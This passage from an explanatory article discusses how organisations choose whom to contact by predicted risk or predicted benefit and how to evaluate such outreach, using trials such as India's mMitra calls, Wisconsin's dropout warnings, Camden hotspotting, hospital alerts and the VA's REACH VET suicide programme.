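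Contact can also backfire on average. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes a large experiment in which a company advised customers to switch to a cheaper tariff. Within three months, 10% of them had left, compared with 6% of customers who got no advice. To decide which customers to advise, if any, a company needs to estimate the effect of the advice, which no ranking by risk can show.

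*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large American trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Treating patients with a systolic pressure of 130 or more lowered their risk of cardiovascular disease by 1.65 percentage points on average. Treating everyone for whom a causal forest predicted a benefit lowered it by 9.36 points. These are averages per patient treated, so they don't show which rule would prevent more disease in total, and the model picked the second group out of the same trial.

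Sometimes the people at highest risk also benefit most from a contact. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper (2025) studied letters that compare a household's electricity use with that of its neighbours and suggest ways to save. The energy company Eversource had randomised these letters among 902,581 customers in New England. The average household cut its use by 9 kilowatt-hours a month, or 1%, but predicted cuts ranged from about 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours. The cut grew steadily with the household's earlier use.

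Knittel and Stolper then compared six models for deciding which households should get letters. The causal forest gave three to five times the net social benefit of the company's own choices, but a model that used only past consumption was competitive with it throughout. Households that use little electricity have little to save, so writing to the heaviest users worked well here. Because the experiment was so large, this finding is much firmer than most results about who benefits.

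### Measuring how well a ranking finds the people who benefit

Evaluators need a way to score a ranking by effect without ever seeing an individual's effect. With a randomised trial, they can compare contacted and uncontacted people within any part of the ranking. Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, compares three common measures:

- Uplift at 20% is the average effect among the top 20% of the ranking.
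- The Qini score compares a ranking with random choice. The evaluator plots the total number of cases prevented against the number of people contacted, and measures the area between this curve and the straight line that random choice would give.
- The targeting-curve measure, or RATE, starts from the average effect among the people on a list minus the average effect in the whole population. The evaluator calculates this for every list length and takes the average, which gives most weight to people at the top because they are on every list.

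In the worked example, the measures give these results:

| | Pattern A, ranked by risk | Pattern B, ranked by risk | Pattern B, ranked by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases prevented with 500 calls | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Uplift at 20% | 5.9 points | 5.5 points | 5.75 points |
| Qini score, in cases | 43.5 | 43.75 | 48.75 |
| Targeting-curve measure | 1.9 points | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |

A Qini score of 43.5 means that contacting people in ranked order prevents 43.5 more cases than contacting them at random, averaged over all list lengths. The score for ranking by risk is almost the same in both patterns, although a team with 500 places would prevent 50 cases in one and 10 in the other. Uplift at 20% doesn't show this difference either, because a list of 2,000 includes the people in pattern B who gain most. Only the targeting-curve measure differs clearly between the patterns.

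Like the ROC area, a measure averaged over every list length can mislead a team that knows how many people it can contact. Such a team should estimate how many cases it would prevent by contacting that many people.

The choice of measure also mattered when Panagopoulos tested 19 methods of estimating effects on 117 research datasets, most of them partly simulated. On one well-known set of simulated problems, a different method came out best on each of the three measures. Researchers often choose methods by how closely they reproduce each person's effect in simulated data, where both outcomes are known. The method chosen this way ranked, on average, only about 13th on uplift at 20%. Simple methods built on a strong prediction model did consistently well, so a team has little reason to start with anything more elaborate.

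### Checking whether estimated effects are accurate

To rank people, an organisation only needs the estimated effects to be in the right order, but to contact everyone whose expected gain exceeds the cost, it also needs them to be the right size. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, define calibration for effects much as for risks. Among people with a predicted effect of 5 points, the average effect should be 5 points. Effects can be calibrated even when the risks behind them are wrong. For example, if a model overstates risk by 10 points both with and without contact, the errors cancel when one risk is subtracted from the other.

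The weakest check compares the average predicted effect with the average effect in a trial. Suppose a team assumes pattern A when the truth is pattern B. Both patterns prevent 250 cases among 10,000 people, so the team's estimates pass this check.

*Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two stronger checks that work with any model. The first fits a straight line relating the effects in a trial to the predicted effects. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences between people are the right size, and a slope of 0 means they are noise. For the team that assumes pattern A, the slope would be about 0.48, so its estimates contain some real information but exaggerate the differences by about a factor of two.

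The other check sorts people into groups by predicted effect and measures the actual effect in each group, which shows where the predictions are wrong. The team predicted an effect of 10 points for its top 500 people and would find 2. It predicted 6 points for the next 500 and would find 8. The slope alone would not have shown that the top group gains less than the group just below it.

Both checks must use people whose data did not go into the estimates. Athey and colleagues followed this rule and found slopes between 0.55 and 0.79 for the causal forest in the student-aid trials. A slope of 0.75 would mean that students whose predicted gain was 4 points above average really gained about 3 points more than average. The standard errors were 0.22 to 0.29, so the true slope could be 1, but a slope of zero was unlikely in every version of the test. When the researchers divided students into quarters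 by predicted effect, the real effects usually rose from one quarter to the next.

Grouping raises the same problem as binning in a calibration plot. Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid groups by keeping a running total of errors in the predicted effects, as is done for predicted risks. If the predictions are too extreme, the total moves away from zero and then comes back. The method also gives a formal test, which earlier checks of this kind lacked.

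A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Fuchs and Kreiss found that a common type of model often ranked people best when tuned for the Qini score, but then gave poor estimates of how widely effects varied.

### The case for ranking by risk

Effects are much harder to estimate than risks. Suppose the team in the example calls a random half of all 10,000 people, and pattern B is true. The estimated effect would have a standard error of 4.4 points in the top 500 and 3.6 points in the next 500. The true effects differ by 6 points, but the estimated difference would have a standard error of 5.6 points, so it could easily be close to zero or have the wrong sign. The team would need about seven times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same trial would easily detect the difference in risk between the two groups, because the gap between 40% and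 24% is about four standard errors.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by estimated effect in five randomised trials. The trials tested grants to very poor households in India, job training, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. In four of the five, people at higher risk seemed to gain more. In the job training trial, the gain was about the same at every level of risk. The uncertainty was large in every trial, and ranking by risk tended to beat random choice, but not conclusively. Ranking by estimated effect clearly beat ranking by risk only in the school trial.

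They then simulated a model with much better information by ranking people on effect estimates that used each person's own outcome. Ranking by effect now did better in all five trials. It usually still did at least as well after they selectively removed data to imitate the biases of ordinary records. They conclude that organisations should worry less about bias and more about collecting enough data. But the simulation probably overstates how well ranking by effect would work, because no real model would know a person's outcome in advance. Using that outcome also makes someone who happened to do well after treatment look like someone who gained from it.

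Many organisations have not run a trial. They can predict risk from records they already hold, but estimates of effects from the same records depend on how staff chose people in the past. Sheth and colleagues describe an intermediate approach. Outreach teams in Washington State first selected the 30% of Medicaid patients at highest risk. One set of clinics continued to call these patients in order of risk, while another switched to the order of benefit predicted by a model trained on earlier outreach. Staff did not know which method had produced their lists.

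Emergency visits and hospital stays fell by 92.4 more per 1,000 patient-months at the clinics that switched than at those that did not, with a 95% interval from 72 to 113. The clinics were not assigned at random, and several of the researchers work for the company that provides the outreach. Only 31% of patients took part, and among them the difference was 208.4. If outreach helps only people who take part, that accounts for about 64 of the 92.4, so some of the difference may have another cause. Both lists came from the same high-risk group, so the study supports ranking high-risk people by benefit but does not test whether to contact people at lower risk.

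Predicting risk is enough when the help works for nearly everyone who needs it. Liu and colleagues compare this to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast of rain. They suggest that a large cash payment to someone about to become homeless may come close to this case, because it would probably prevent homelessness in most cases. Few phone calls are that reliable. In a programme that sent unemployed Americans to compulsory training, those a model expected to stay on benefits longest did not generally gain more than others.

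An organisation may also choose to put the worst-off first even if others would gain more. In pattern B, calling the top 500 prevents 10 cases and calling the next 500 prevents 40, so a team that weighs outcomes by need would have to value a prevented case in the top group more than four times as highly to call that group first. Sharma and Wilder calculated similar weights for their trials. Where ranking by effect had an advantage, a policymaker would usually need to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th for ranking by risk to do better.

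Some people would reject this calculation because they believe those in greatest need have a claim to help, however little it achieves. Ranking by benefit can also shift help between social groups. Liu and colleagues studied supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, which lets defendants go home before trial under conditions such as electronic monitoring. Supervision reduced missed court dates more for white defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants at the same level of risk. Choosing people by effect would therefore have changed the racial mix of those under supervision. Whether that was fair would depend partly on whether supervision was a help or a burden. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good moral reasons to rank by risk, but they want officials to state and defend those reasons instead of presenting the ranking as the efficient choice.

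The argument for contacting the people in greatest need first is weakest when contact barely helps them. Under pattern B, a team that calls the top 500 first reaches 200 people who would otherwise have the outcome and prevents it for 10 of them. Inoue argues that finding a group with high risk and low benefit should prompt a search for a different treatment. The team could call the next 500 people and consider what the top 500 need instead, perhaps a home visit or a caseworker. It would then have to estimate the effect of that service separately, because the effect of a phone call doesn't show who would benefit from a visit.

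## Measuring what the contacts achieved

To work out how many outcomes the calls prevented, a team has to estimate what would have happened to the same people without a call. A randomised trial gives the most reliable estimate because it assigns people to the service at random. An organisation that can't run a trial may compare people just above a risk-score cut-off with people just below it, or compare outcomes before and after the service began.

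### Two ways to analyse the same trial

Suppose an organisation randomly divides 20,000 people into two groups, or arms, of 10,000, each with the same mix of risks as the worked example. The team calls the 500 people with the highest scores in the first arm and nobody in the second. Suppose also that pattern A is true, so a call removes a quarter of a person's risk.

The obvious analysis compares the whole arms. The first should have 950 cases and the second 1,000, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

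√(0.095 × 0.905 ÷ 10,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0042

or 0.42 points. The effect is barely larger than its standard error, so the trial has only about a 22% chance of detecting it.

The evaluator can instead run the model on the second arm as well, and mark the 500 people whom the team would have called. The evaluator would expect about 150 of the 500 people called in the first arm to have the outcome, compared with 200 of the 500 marked in the second. The difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 3, which gives about a 91% chance of detecting it.

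Both analyses measure the same 50 prevented cases. Since the team called one person in 20, multiplying the whole-arm difference by 20 gives the effect per call, again 10 points. But the standard error also grows twentyfold, to 8.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from −6 to 26 points, compared with 4 to 16 for the listed people.

The extra noise comes from the 9,500 people in each arm who would not have been on the list. The calls can't affect them, but chance typically makes their case counts differ by about 38 between the arms, nearly as many as the 50 cases the calls prevent.

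Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) call the whole-arm comparison the base estimator and the comparison of listed people the subgroup estimator. They tested both on simulated trials with 5,000 people per arm and contact for 20% of them. The simulations covered invented data, tuberculosis patients taking medication, and an Indian phone service for mothers. The subgroup estimator's intervals were 33% to 42% as wide as the base estimator's. The base estimator sometimes needed ten times as many people to get intervals as narrow.

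The advantage is greatest when a team can contact only a few people. In the example, the standard errors are:

| People called in an arm of 10,000 | Effect per call | Standard error, whole arms | Standard error, listed people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 42 points | 6.7 points |
| 500 | 10 points | 8.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 2,000 | 5.9 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |

With 100 calls, the whole-arm comparison is about six times as noisy. In the simulations, it was up to eight times as noisy in the most extreme settings, such as a very small budget.

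Comparing only listed people can be the noisier method if people near the cut-off have very different outcomes from everyone else. A few of them may be on the list in one arm but not the other, which can then shift the result considerably. In an example Boehmer and colleagues built to show this, the subgroup estimator's intervals were about 20% wider than the base estimator's. They also offer a weighted average of the two estimators as a safeguard, though in their main simulations it performed almost exactly like the subgroup estimator.

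The subgroup estimator can also show which part of the list benefits from the calls. Suppose pattern B is true and the team calls the top 1,000 people in one arm. The calls prevent 50 cases, so the whole-arm difference is 0.5 points, the same as for 500 calls in pattern A. If the team compares the called people with their counterparts in the other arm, 500 at a time, the expected effect is 2 points in the first 500 and 8 points in the second. The standard errors are about 3 and 2.5 points, so the trial would probably detect the benefit in the second group.

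A small trial would probably not detect a reduction in risk from 40% to 38%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each arm would need about 9,300 listed people. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a service does nothing. The Zurich trial of calls about MRI appointments found almost no difference in missed appointments, but the standard error of the rate in the group assigned to a call alone was 2.5 points, so the result is compatible with a real reduction of several points.

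### Why a ranked list complicates the statistics

If a team calls the 500 people with the highest scores in an arm, whether one person gets a call depends on who else is in that arm. One more high-risk person would push the person in 500th place off the list. The standard formulas for confidence intervals, however, assume that people's results are independent. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) observe in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* that a trial of a ranking therefore yields only one independent sample of its performance, however many people take part. A fixed threshold, such as calling everyone with a score above 30%, avoids the problem because each person's call depends only on their own score.

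The dependence causes few problems in large trials. Boehmer and colleagues prove that both estimators are approximately normally distributed when the arms are large, which justifies the usual kind of confidence interval. In 1,000 simulated trials for each setting, the 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.5% to 95.6% of the time. An ordinary test that ignores the dependence also gave approximately valid intervals for the subgroup estimator.

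Mate and colleagues reduce the noise differently, by considering trials in which people had swapped arms. Two people in different arms can be swapped if doing so would not change who gets a call in either arm. Their outcomes would have been just as likely in the swapped trial, so the evaluator can count that trial's result too. Averaging over all such swaps evens out chance differences among people whom the list does not affect, and it reduced error by up to about 70% in their tests. Boehmer and colleagues argue that this method and the subgroup estimator reduce noise by similar amounts, but that only the subgroup estimator provides confidence intervals.

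To use the subgroup estimator, a team must produce the uncalled arm's list at the same time and by the same rules as the treated arm's. If the service calls people weekly and only once each, the team must also leave people off the uncalled arm's later lists once the model has picked them. The team can later evaluate any other list, as long as everyone on it in the treated arm got a call. A team that calls 1,000 people in one trial can therefore evaluate every shorter list from the same ranking.

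### Phone calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, runs mMitra, a service that phones pregnant women and new mothers with a recorded health message every week until the child is a year old. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers call some women themselves to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

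In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) review five years of work on a model that chooses whom to phone. The model treats a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It estimates her chance of being engaged next week in four cases, depending on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. Software combines these four probabilities into a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest reward for not calling her that would make calling and not calling equally good over the long run. The score therefore ranks women by how much a call should help rather than by their risk of dropping out.

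The first trial began in April 2021 with 23,003 women in three groups. The first group got no calls from health workers. In the second, health workers phoned women in order of enrolment, and in the third, they phoned the women the model ranked highest. According to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the second and third groups each got about 225 calls a week for seven weeks, enough to reach 20% of the women in each, and the callers did not know which group a woman was in.

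A later trial put 9,000 women into three groups of 3,000. One group got no calls. The other two each got 300 calls a week for six weeks, with a different version of the model choosing whom to call in each group. The two-stage version learns to predict the four probabilities as accurately as possible and then ranks the women. The decision-focused version learns directly from how much listening its ranking would have produced in past data.

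The researchers counted engagement drops, which are the weeks of listening a group loses relative to its level at the start:

| Trial | Who got calls | Share of the group called | Reduction in engagement drops, compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,003 women | Earliest enrolled | 20% | 5% |
| 23,003 women | Chosen by the two-stage model | 20% | 32% |
| 9,000 women | Chosen by the two-stage model | 60% | 10% |
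| 9,000 women | Chosen by the decision-focused model | 60% | 31% |

In the first trial, calling the people on the model's list did better than making no calls (p = 0.044), while calling people in order of enrolment had no detectable effect (p = 0.74). The comparison between the two lists was less conclusive (p = 0.098). In the second trial, the group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening. The decision-focused list prevented 560 of those lost weeks with its 1,800 calls, or about 31 weeks per 100 calls. The two-stage list prevented 181, or about 10 weeks per 100 calls.

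These results compare whole groups, so chance affects them a good deal. The two-stage method cut losses by 32% when health workers phoned a fifth of the women but by only 10% when they phoned three-fifths. Differences between the women in the two trials may explain part of that gap, but some of it could easily be chance.

Boehmer and colleagues reanalysed the second trial with the subgroup estimator. Over the original ten weeks, they could not establish a positive average effect for the two-stage list, and the lower end of the interval for the decision-focused list was around zero. They then looked only at women the model picked in the first week, the first two weeks, and so on up to the first five. For the decision-focused list, the effect was positive and statistically significant each time. For the two-stage list, the early calls had a significant effect only after they adjusted for differences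 between the women in each group.

The trial had called so many women because its researchers relied on the whole-arm comparison, which is very imprecise when few people get calls. But a longer list also includes women who gain less, which lowers the average effect. With the subgroup estimator, a smaller and cheaper trial could have given a clearer result.

Following the women for 25 weeks instead of ten raised the estimated effects more than it widened the intervals, so the benefit of a call seems to last. Some caution is reasonable because Boehmer and colleagues tried several time periods and list lengths after the trial ended. Their mathematical guarantees cover only the unadjusted result for the first week's calls.

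### When only the people who answer count

ARMMAN wants healthier mothers and babies, and listening to messages is a stand-in for that. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 34,453 women that tested whether the calls also changed behaviour. The researchers assigned half of the women to be eligible for calls, and health workers phoned about 35% of that half between February and April 2024. The researchers also ran the model on the other half and recorded whom it would have chosen. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in later asked 23 questions about health and care.

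The women called scored 28% higher on the question about taking calcium pills after delivery (p = 0.041), 22% higher on the one about iron pills (p = 0.098), and 9% higher on one about the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008). With 23 questions, at least one would probably have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone, and none of these three results would be significant after a standard correction for the number of questions. They are encouraging but much weaker evidence than the trials of listening.

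The choice of whom to survey raises a more serious problem. In the group eligible for calls, the researchers surveyed only women who had answered the health worker's call. The other group received no such calls, so there they surveyed women the model would have chosen, including any who would not have answered. Women who answer their phones may well be easier to reach in general and more likely to take their pills.

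This choice can change the result substantially. Suppose that half of the top 500 in the worked example answer the phone, that those who answer have a 30% risk and the others 50%, and that the calls have no effect. Comparing the 250 people who answered with the whole top 500 in the other arm would give rates of 30% and 40%, so the calls would seem to prevent a quarter of cases.

Dasgupta and colleagues reduced the problem by matching women in the two groups on the Whittle index. Everyone in the final comparison had also answered the survey call, which excluded some women who never pick up. But the index describes how a woman listens to recorded messages, so it may not capture whether she answers a health worker's call or follows advice.

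A safer method compares everyone on the list, including people who did not answer, with everyone who would have been on it. If the calls do nothing for people who don't answer, dividing the result by the share who answered gives the effect on people who answered. In pattern A, the effect on the whole list is 10 points. If half of the people answered, the effect on them would be 20 points, with a standard error of 6. An earlier survey of mMitra women included everyone the model chose, whether or not they answered, and did not find a conclusive effect. Dasgupta and colleagues blame this partly on dilution by women who never answered, but the earlier approach did compare similar groups.

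### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

When an organisation contacts everyone past a cut-off, the people just past it hardly differ in risk from the people just short of it, who are not contacted. Regression discontinuity compares these two groups. The analyst plots outcomes against scores, fits one line to the people slightly above the cut-off and another to those slightly below it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. If nothing else changes at that score, the gap is the effect of contact. The method fails if staff can move scores across the cut-off, or if another service uses the same cut-off.

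The estimate applies only to people at the cut-off. In the worked example with a list of 500, the cut-off falls between a group that gains 10 points and a group that gains 6 in pattern A, and between groups that gain 2 and 8 in pattern B. If the effect changes smoothly from one group to the next, the results are roughly:

| | Average effect on the 500 people listed | Effect at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
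| Pattern A | 10 points | 8 points |
| Pattern B | 2 points | 5 points |

In pattern B, an evaluator who took the effect at the cut-off as the average effect would claim that the calls prevented 25 cases, when they prevented 10. But the effect at the cut-off is the right figure for deciding whether to make the list slightly longer or shorter.

Few people are close to any cut-off, so the estimates are imprecise. With 100 people on each side and a risk of around 30%, the standard error of the difference is between 6 and 7 percentage points, and fitting the two lines increases it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied the method in four general medicine units of an academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to review patients whose score passed a threshold. At the threshold, the alert reduced the share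 of patients who needed an escalation in care, such as a move to intensive care, by 10.4 points. The 95% interval was 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true benefit could be very large or close to zero.

### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Wisconsin launched a statewide dropout warning system in 2012. It uses more than 40 characteristics, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. The state labels every pupil low, moderate or high risk and shares the labels with schools, where counsellors use them mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. Each year about 11% of pupils are labelled high risk and 6% moderate risk.

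In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analysed records of more than 200,000 eighth-graders whose later graduation they could check. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The statewide rate was about 90%, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.80.

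The scores were badly calibrated and underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. They still ranked pupils well overall, but the size of the error differed between groups. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35% and other pupils around 60%. A school contacting pupils in order of score, lowest first, would therefore have reached these white pupils before the others, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

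To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs, in districts that had logged in to the system. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 12), and a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by 2 points (−3 to 7). A 5-point gain would be substantial, equal to the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no effect, because only 1,888 pupils in nearly a decade of statewide records were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be compared.

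The estimate has other limits. It measures the effect of the label, and schools may respond to the same label with tutoring, counselling or nothing. Schools could also move the cut-off, which would make any jump at the statewide cut-off harder to detect. The estimate provides little information about the pupils at greatest risk, who are far from the cut-off.

Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere have shown little effect either. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to measure graduation well.

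Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as its size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11% whom the full model rated as least likely to graduate, 61% graduated on time. Of the 11% whom the school and district model rated as least likely, 68% did.

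They argue that this gap makes no difference to the benefit. If help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points, any pupil whose chance is below 95% can gain the full 5 points, and both groups are far below that. With about 65,000 pupils in each grade, either list has about 7,150 names, and helping everyone on it would produce about 360 more graduates. The state could skip the individual scores and direct help to struggling schools, which is cheaper and easier to explain, and allows for help such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

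The argument depends on help having the same effect on every pupil. If help removed a quarter of each pupil's risk, as in pattern A, the pupils chosen individually would gain 9.75 points on average and those chosen by school 8 points. Choosing pupils by individual score would then produce about 125 more graduates per grade. But the pupils chosen by school could instead gain more. They had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that they may respond better to help because they are closer to graduating. The Wisconsin data are not enough to tell which group would gain more, because nobody measured how the effect varies with risk among pupils far from the cut-off.

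Choosing by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools. A tenth of the test pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not on the school-based list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these schools have more staff time for each pupil in difficulty. They also warn that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not hold in a place like New York City.

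### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest evaluation, comparing people's outcomes before and after they joined a programme, is often badly wrong because people tend to join when things are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In the worked example, suppose everyone's risk stays the same from one year to the next, and a programme enrols the 1,000 people who had the outcome this year. About 200 of them come from the top group, with a 40% risk, but 260 come from the bottom group, with a risk of only 5.2%. Even if the programme had no effect, only about 169 of the 1,000 would have the outcome again next year, so a before-and-after comparison would make it appear to have prevented 83% of cases. About 831 of the 9,000 people who did not have the outcome this year would have it next year, so the total would not change.

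A programme in Camden, New Jersey, became well known for "hotspotting", which concentrates help on the few patients who use hospitals most. Nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients after they left hospital, coordinated their medical care and connected them with social services. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial of 800 patients who had all been in hospital at least twice within about six months (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2020).

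Among patients in the programme, admissions fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they enrolled and the six months after, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients were readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. The 95% interval for the difference ran from about 6 points in the programme's favour to 8 points against it, so a modest benefit is still possible, but not one close to 38 points.

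A risk model can create the same illusion unintentionally. If scores jump after an arrest or a hospital stay, people will be at the top of the list partly because something has just gone wrong. Their next few months will usually go better whether or not anyone calls.

### A hospital alert and a fall in deaths

The rapid response alert used in the 11 New Jersey hospitals goes off when a patient enters the highest-risk category, which began at a score of 60 out of 100, Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024. A study of the alert published in 2026 covered 23,132 high-risk patients. The share of these patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alert, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the company that runs the hospitals.

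Regression to the mean, the problem in Camden, does not explain this result. The study compared different patients before and after the change, and both groups consisted of people whose scores had reached a peak, so regression to the mean should affect them about equally. But the raw odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) fell by 24%, and by only 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore came from measured differences between the groups, and there may have been other differences that the researchers couldn't measure.

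The way the study defined its patients could also bias the result. If staff check vital signs more often once an alert is running, more patients with brief, harmless changes may reach the top category. Suppose 1,000 patients reached it before the alert and 231 died. If closer monitoring added 330 patients with a 5% risk of dying, the death rate would fall to 18.6% without any lives being saved. An evaluator can check for this by tracking deaths among all patients, whatever their scores.

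The fall in deaths may be too large for the extra rapid response calls alone to explain. The share of high-risk patients who got a call rose by 12 percentage points, and deaths fell by about 3.3 points after adjustment for patients' risk. If the extra calls alone caused that fall, every 100 of them saved about 27 lives. But only about 23 in 100 high-risk patients were dying before the alert was introduced, so the extra calls could explain the whole fall only if they went mainly to the patients most likely to die. Otherwise, calls that would have happened anyway must have come earlier, or something else must have helped.

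The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the patient record and automatic notifications, all of which the hospitals introduced together. At most, the study is therefore evidence for the whole package. Rutgers Health reports that the hospitals first tested the system at their main academic centre and then extended it to the other ten. If the hospitals had started in random order, those still waiting could have served as a control group at little extra cost.

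It is also unclear which events count as success. At the New Jersey hospitals, an increase in rapid response calls was a sign that the alert was working, but the study of the four general medicine units counted such calls as escalations that the alert was meant to prevent. Deaths are a better measure than rapid response calls because the same change in calls could be read as success or failure.

A trial of a different hospital warning system, which used notes and records as nurses entered them, did measure deaths this way. It randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the warning system or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients admitted. The trial counted every patient in each unit, so closer monitoring could not change who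 was in the comparison. It is therefore stronger evidence than the New Jersey study that an alert can save lives, though earlier trials of hospital warning systems had mixed results.

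## Rare and grave events: suicide outreach and chatbot alerts

In the hospital trial, about one patient in a hundred died in the units without the warning system, which was enough deaths for a trial of 60,000 admissions to detect a difference. Suicides and planned attacks are so much rarer that even a detector that is nearly always right produces mostly false alarms, and an evaluator may be unable to count the missed cases or measure the effect of the contacts.

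### What rarity does to precision

Suppose a chatbot company has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious violence. Its detector flags 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

| | Real cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 | 1,000,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

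Precision is about 0.1%, or one real case in every 1,011 flagged users. By other measures the detector looks superb, with recall of 99%, a lift of nearly 1,000 and an ROC area above 0.99. Catching the last 10 cases would not noticeably change its precision, which depends almost entirely on how often it flags harmless users:

| Share of harmless users flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
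| 1% | 10 million | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 50% |

An evaluator needs a very large test to show that a detector belongs in the last row. If the detector flags none of n harmless users, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Testing 3,000 harmless users without a false alarm supports a rate below about 0.1%, and supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million.

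Missed cases are even harder to count. A child-protection team can find them by visiting a random sample of families not on its list, but in this example staff who checked unflagged users at random would find one missed case per 100 million people. Even if the detector caught only half of the real cases, they would have to check about two million unflagged users to find one it missed.

### Shorter lists, human review and cheaper contact

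An organisation can choose to act only on the flagged users with the highest scores. If 100 of the top 1,000 were planning violence, precision would rise from 0.1% to 10%, but the 900 lower-ranked users who were also planning violence would get no contact.

It can also have people read what the software flags. At five minutes each, reading a million flags would take about 50 people working full time for a year. If reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would pass on 891 real cases and 10,000 false alarms, so precision would be 8%. If a second team reviewed those with the same error rates, it would pass on 802 real cases and 100 false alarms, and precision would be 89%.

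In practice the second review would help less, because both teams read the same words. A joke or a passage from a thriller that fooled the first team may well fool the second. Review also loses real cases. The reviewers dismissed 188, in addition to the 10 the detector missed.

Finally, the organisation can make the first contact simple and harmless. Acting on every flag makes sense only if it will accept about 1,010 false alarms per true case. That is absurd for a police visit, but it may be reasonable for a message that shows a helpline number. For example, ChatGPT interrupts people who try to find sexual images of children, explains the consequences and points them towards help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, even if the flag was a mistake,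 but only repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

### REACH VET's monthly list

In 2017 the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began REACH VET, a programme to prevent suicide among its patients. Every month a statistical model scores the suicide risk of everyone who has had VA care in the past two years, using their diagnoses, medication, use of health services, previous suicide attempts and personal characteristics. Each of 141 facilities gets a list of its patients in the top 0.1%. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, who review each patient's treatment, get in touch, and offer help such as closer follow-up or a safety plan (a written set of steps for getting through a crisis).

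The model's developers judged it mainly by what they called risk concentration, which is essentially lift. Patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, calculated the other measures, using five months of data from 2018. On average there were 6.28 million patients a month, of whom 6,276 were on the list. The table counts what happened to them in the following 30 days:

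| | Suicides | Suicides and attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among all patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Cases on the list | 3.4 | 325 |
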